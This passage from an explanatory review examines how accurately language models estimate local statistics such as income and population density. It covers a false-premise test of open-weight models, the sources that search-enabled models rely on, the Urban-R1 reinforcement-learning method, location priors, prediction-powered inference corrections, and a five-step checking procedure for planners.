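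GPT-5.4 produced the overly smooth income maps described earlier even though its prompts included the movement data. The data therefore improved its ranking of neighbourhoods somewhat but didn't restore the differences between adjacent ones. The published results don't report rich and poor neighbourhoods separately, so they can't show whether the accuracy gap between them narrowed.

Reference values helped much more than movement data. A plain regression on numerical summaries of satellite data, trained on block groups with known incomes, reached correlations of 0.587 in Boston, 0.611 in Chicago and 0.570 in New York. A city that has measured incomes in some neighbourhoods should probably use those figures before buying phone data.

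### Whether models keep to the facts in the prompt

Local data can only help if the model uses it. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) tested whether models do so by giving them a short factual brief on a site and then contradicting it. For each brief, a program worked out which streets a person could reach on foot from a given point and summarised the population, buildings, shops and services there. The models received the finished figures, so they had no arithmetic to do, and were instructed to put the brief before their general knowledge.

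Each conversation had three questions, and the third contained a false premise:

- On Chicago's West Side, the brief listed 119 places and no supermarket. The user praised the area's supermarkets and asked whether it would suit someone who cooks a lot.
- In central Paris, the brief gave about 26,800 residents per square kilometre. The user called the area one of the city's calmer, lower-density corners.
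- In Hanoi's Old Quarter, the brief gave about 40,500 residents per square kilometre. The user said that hardly anyone lived there.

A model earned one point for rejecting the premise with evidence from the brief, half a point for hedging or for correcting the premise without that evidence, and none for accepting it. Perez ran each conversation ten times with 16 configurations of open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The models earned 65 per cent of the possible points in Chicago, 43 per cent in Paris and 14 per cent in Hanoi.

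| Models | Points out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion weights | 22.5–23 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 to 14 billion weights | 10–20.5 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2, 1 to 8 billion weights | 2–6.5 |
| Gemma 3, 1 to 12 billion weights | 1–4 |

A model's size mattered less than its family and generation. The smallest Qwen3 model did better than the largest Gemma 3 model, and Gemma 4 scored about six times as high as a Gemma 3 model of the same size. Letting models reason before answering made them 2.6 to 4.6 times slower and did not consistently help.

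Many models failed despite understanding the brief. Llama 3.1 8B correctly stated in its first two answers that the Chicago brief listed no supermarket, but then accepted the user's supermarkets in eight of ten runs. The Hanoi brief included a caveat that resident counts can be very low in commercial districts. Several models presented this as a fact about the Old Quarter and used it against the brief.

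The test has only one site per city, and the Hanoi premise was harder to reject because half of it was true (the district is full of shops and tourists). The fall from Chicago to Hanoi therefore does not establish an accuracy gap between rich and poor countries. Perez also used a language model to label the answers, and its labels agreed least with a human annotator's on the third question. The larger commercial models may accept such premises less often. Still, a planner who writes "since this is a poor area" into a question risks getting an estimate that repeats the assumption, even when the prompt includes the right figures.

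### Letting the model search the web

Web search works well against accuracy gaps that arise when a model fails to recall a published figure. In *WorldBench*, the Cohere model with search had nearly equal errors on national statistics for rich and poor countries. Search can bring its own problems for a visibility gap, because the model then depends on which sources it finds and selects.

*Web search in Latin America* compared these sources for 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine countries. The researchers sent questions about the events to Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to four models with web search: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity's Sonar. They varied the language of the question and the location of the user, for a total of 49,207 requests.

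When a user asked from inside the country in the local language, 41.3 per cent of the search engines' news sources were domestic. The share was lower for all four models, with gaps ranging from 3.6 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 11.6 for Perplexity. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where the average domestic share was above half for every system. The share was generally higher for countries with more websites registered under their own internet suffix, such as .br for Brazil, which fits the idea that places with more documentation are more visible.

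The researchers measured diversity by how often different answers relied on the same outlets:

effective number of outlets = 1 / probability that two outlets match

The effective number of outlets is 1 divided by the chance that two outlets, each picked at random from a different answer, are the same. If they match 1 per cent of the time, the effective number is 100. For questions in English about events in a single country, all four models had a lower effective number than the search engines. In local languages, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity again had a lower number than the search engines, but Grok had a higher one.

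The study used older models and examined where their information came from, but did not check whether their answers were correct. A foreign newspaper can quote a Peruvian census figure as accurately as a local one can, so the result matters less for statistics than for questions about what a neighbourhood is like or what has changed there recently. Local reporters are more likely to have covered those subjects.

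### Rewarding accurate estimates

Developers can also try to change what the model has learned. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Urban-R1* that ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers teaches shortcuts that fail in unfamiliar places. In one example, a fine-tuned model took a lack of landmarks as a sign of cheap housing and rated an area's prices at 4.8, when the reference value was 8.5.

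They used reinforcement learning instead, in which the model tries out answers and a program scores them. They started from Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model that accepts images, and trained it like this:

1. Give the model a satellite image of a region with its coordinates, address and nearby places. Ask for one quantity, such as economic output, on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9.
2. Have the model write several answers, each with its own reasoning.
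3. Give each answer a reward of (1 − λ) × accuracy + λ × format. Accuracy depends on the distance from the reference value, format is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the balance between them.
4. Compare each answer with the others for the same region: advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
5. Make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

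If four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Their advantages are then about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3, so the first answer is reinforced the most.

The table shows the rank correlations in regions that Wang and colleagues had kept out of the training data.

| Quantity | GPT-4o | Qwen with ordinary fine-tuning | Urban-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
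| Economic output | 0.734 | 0.738 | 0.833 |
| Carbon emissions | 0.728 | 0.691 | 0.839 |
| Population | 0.899 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| Poverty | 0.630 | 0.808 | 0.915 |
| House prices | −0.009 | 0.363 | 0.765 |

The fine-tuned Qwen (middle column) is a fairer comparison for Urban-R1 than GPT-4o, which had no training on these tasks. Urban-R1 did better than the fine-tuned Qwen on all five quantities, so the training method seems to matter, not just the extra data. The large improvement for house prices may not carry over to other cities, because all the house price data come from New York, Melbourne and Singapore.

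Satellite images may explain part of the success. For regions in the training data, a version given only the image estimated economic output almost as well as the full model (R² of 0.824 against 0.836). A model that can estimate output from buildings and roads depends less on what people have written about the place. Images alone did not work for house prices, where R² fell from 0.723 to −0.691.

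The evidence that Urban-R1 reduces geographic bias is weaker than the evidence that it improves accuracy. Its reward does not compare one part of the world with another. Wang and colleagues begin with GPT-4o's tendency to overestimate economic output in Europe and underestimate it in Africa, but they measure bias in new regions only by rank correlation, which can be perfect even if every African figure is far too low. Average signed errors, reported separately for Africa and Europe, would show whether Urban-R1 reduces this bias.

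### Combining a model with a location prior

Retraining requires access to a model's weights, which most commercial developers don't share. Wongso and colleagues therefore looked for a method that leaves the model unchanged. Their benchmark, GeoDecisions, includes the ratings of residents described earlier and a second task, in which decision models choose the right label for a photograph or satellite image.

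For the image task, they measured whether a model's errors cluster on the map. A model that is wrong almost everywhere will have clusters of errors wherever there are photographs, so they subtract the score that would arise by chance:

corrected score = clustering of the actual errors − clustering after shuffling

Shuffling moves the right and wrong answers to random locations but keeps the number of each. A corrected score near zero therefore means the errors are spread randomly, however many there are.

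On everyday photographs, the four open decision models were right 62.8 to 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.1 per cent for a conventional image classifier. But their errors were three to five times as clustered, with scores of 19.5 to 28.2, compared with 5.9 for the classifier. An overall accuracy figure would not show this clustering.

Most of the decision models' bias in rating residents came from their base models, but the extra training sometimes added more. On attractiveness, Gemma-4-31B had a bias score of −0.01, and both decision models built from it scored 0.33. A company that chooses a base model for its low bias should therefore also test the finished product.

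Wongso and colleagues' remedy for the image task is a location prior, which is an estimate of how common each label is at a given place. It comes from a separate, much smaller program trained on the locations of labelled images. They multiply the two sets of probabilities:

p(label | image and location) ∝ p(label | image) × p(label | location)

The symbol ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model classifies a photograph of a bird and gives three species probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The prior for the photograph's location gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.05, 0.24 and 0.03, which rescale to about 0.16, 0.75 and 0.09, making the second species clearly the most likely.

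The prior raised the accuracy of the open decision models by 25 to 27 percentage points on one large set of species photographs and by 13 to 14 points on another. On the first set, their clustering scores also fell from 34–54 to 6–7. Accuracy rose by 4 to 6 points on satellite images but didn't improve on everyday photographs, presumably because objects such as bicycles look much the same anywhere. Writing the coordinates into the prompt helped far less than the prior, so the models seem to have trouble using location in that form.

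The method has not been tried on urban statistics. A prior for population density or income would need training on reference values, and it might be inaccurate where those are scarce. The method also can't help with judgements linked to a place's wealth, such as ratings of its residents' morality, because they have no correct value.

### Correcting estimates with a measured sample

A small survey can remove a directional error from an average without any change to the model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gave the method its current name in machine learning. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that its basic formula for a mean is the same as one that survey statisticians published in the 1970s:

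corrected mean = mean estimate for all N places + mean of (reference value − estimate) in the n measured places

Suppose a model estimates the share of residents near rapid transit in 1,000 districts, and its estimates average 52 per cent. A planner measures 50 randomly chosen districts and finds that the model's estimates for them are 6 points too high on average. The corrected mean for the 1,000 districts is 52 − 6 = 46 per cent.

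The correction has a standard error of

√( (1 − n/N) × S² / n )

where S is the standard deviation of the model's errors, which the planner can estimate from the sample. If S is 10 points, the standard error is √(0.95 × 100 / 50), or about 1.4 points. The true mean is then probably between 43 and 49 per cent.

The planner could also ignore the model and average the 50 measurements. The same formula applies, but S is now the standard deviation of the true shares. If that is 20 points, the standard error is about 2.8 points, twice that of the corrected mean. The planner would need to measure about 174 districts to match the corrected mean's precision without the model.

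The correction is right on average however bad the model is, but a bad model can make it less precise than the measurements alone. A later version of the method therefore gives the model an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected mean = mean reference value in the sample + λ × (mean estimate for all places − mean estimate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the model's estimates. The best λ is the slope of a line that predicts the reference value from the estimate, so it is close to zero when the estimates carry little information about the reference values.

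The correction depends on how the planner picks the districts to measure. If surveyors go mainly to districts that are easy to reach, the average error there may differ from the average error elsewhere. Districts can have unequal chances of selection if the planner knows those chances and weights for them, giving a district with half the usual chance twice the usual weight. According to *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (Shirota, 2026), this weighting keeps the correction unbiased even when nearby districts have similar errors. When the chances are unknown, the correction can leave an error that the standard error doesn't reflect.

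The model must also stay the same. Mozer warns that providers often update their models without notice, so errors measured in one version may not apply to estimates from the next.

### Why one correction can fail a city

A correct overall mean can hide a large error in one city. Suppose the 1,000 districts belong to ten cities with 100 districts each. The model runs 8 points too high in nine of the cities and 12 points too low in the tenth, which averages out to 6 points too high. Subtracting 6 everywhere has these effects:

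| | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Each of nine cities | +8 | +2 |
| Tenth city | −12 | −18 |
| All 1,000 districts | +6 | 0 |

The overall mean is now exactly right and the estimates for nine cities have improved, but the estimate for the tenth is worse than before. If the planner uses the estimates to compare cities, the tenth still looks 20 points worse than it should relative to the others. Measuring more districts doesn't help, because a larger sample only makes the 6-point correction more precise. Mozer proves this for experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one, and the same algebra applies to cities.

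Calculating a separate correction for each city solves this problem but requires more measurements. If 5 of the 50 measured districts are in each city and the errors within a city have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of one city's correction is about 3.5 points. Reducing it to 1.4 would take about 25 districts per city, or 250 in all. If that is too many to measure, a standard rule is to measure more districts in the cities where the model's errors vary most, and only a few where the error is nearly the same in every district.

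Planners can also move each city's correction part of the way toward an estimate based on the other cities. Statisticians call such methods small area estimation. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) found this kind of pooling crucial when each group had little data.

Borrowing is a form of shrinkage, however, and it has the same weakness. The tenth city needs a correction of +12, but the overall correction is −6. Using the midpoint, +3, leaves the city's estimate 9 points too low. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the groups with the least data borrow the most, so their estimates suffer most when the assumptions behind the borrowing are wrong. A planner who suspects that a city is unusual should collect more data there.

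### A short checking procedure

Someone with a list of places and a model can find most of the serious errors in five steps.

1. Compare the model with the mean. Ask about places that have published figures, and check whether the RMSE is lower than that of guessing their average every time. For rankings, try a simple rule too. In Cook County, ordering tracts by land area alone gave a rank correlation of 0.79 with their populations, which makes the 0.87 and 0.84 that Shah and colleagues found for their two main models look less impressive.
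2. Repeat the query several times, with different wording and without hinting at the answer. Widely scattered answers suggest guessing, and so does the same answer for every place. Some scatter is normal, such as the 12 to 14 per cent in the Cook County tests.
3. Test the sums. Where areas nest inside each other, ask separately about the whole and its parts. A large mismatch means that some of the estimates are wrong.
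4. Sample locally. Measure a random selection of the places that the estimates are for, since the published figures in the first step probably come from better-documented places. Make sure that the sample includes every type of place that matters to the decision, and use it to correct the estimates.
5. Report the error by type of place, such as rich and poor or central and outlying districts. Give the average size of the error and its direction for each type, along with the number of measured places and of those for which the model gave no usable answer. If one type has only three measured districts, readers should know that its error is still largely unknown.
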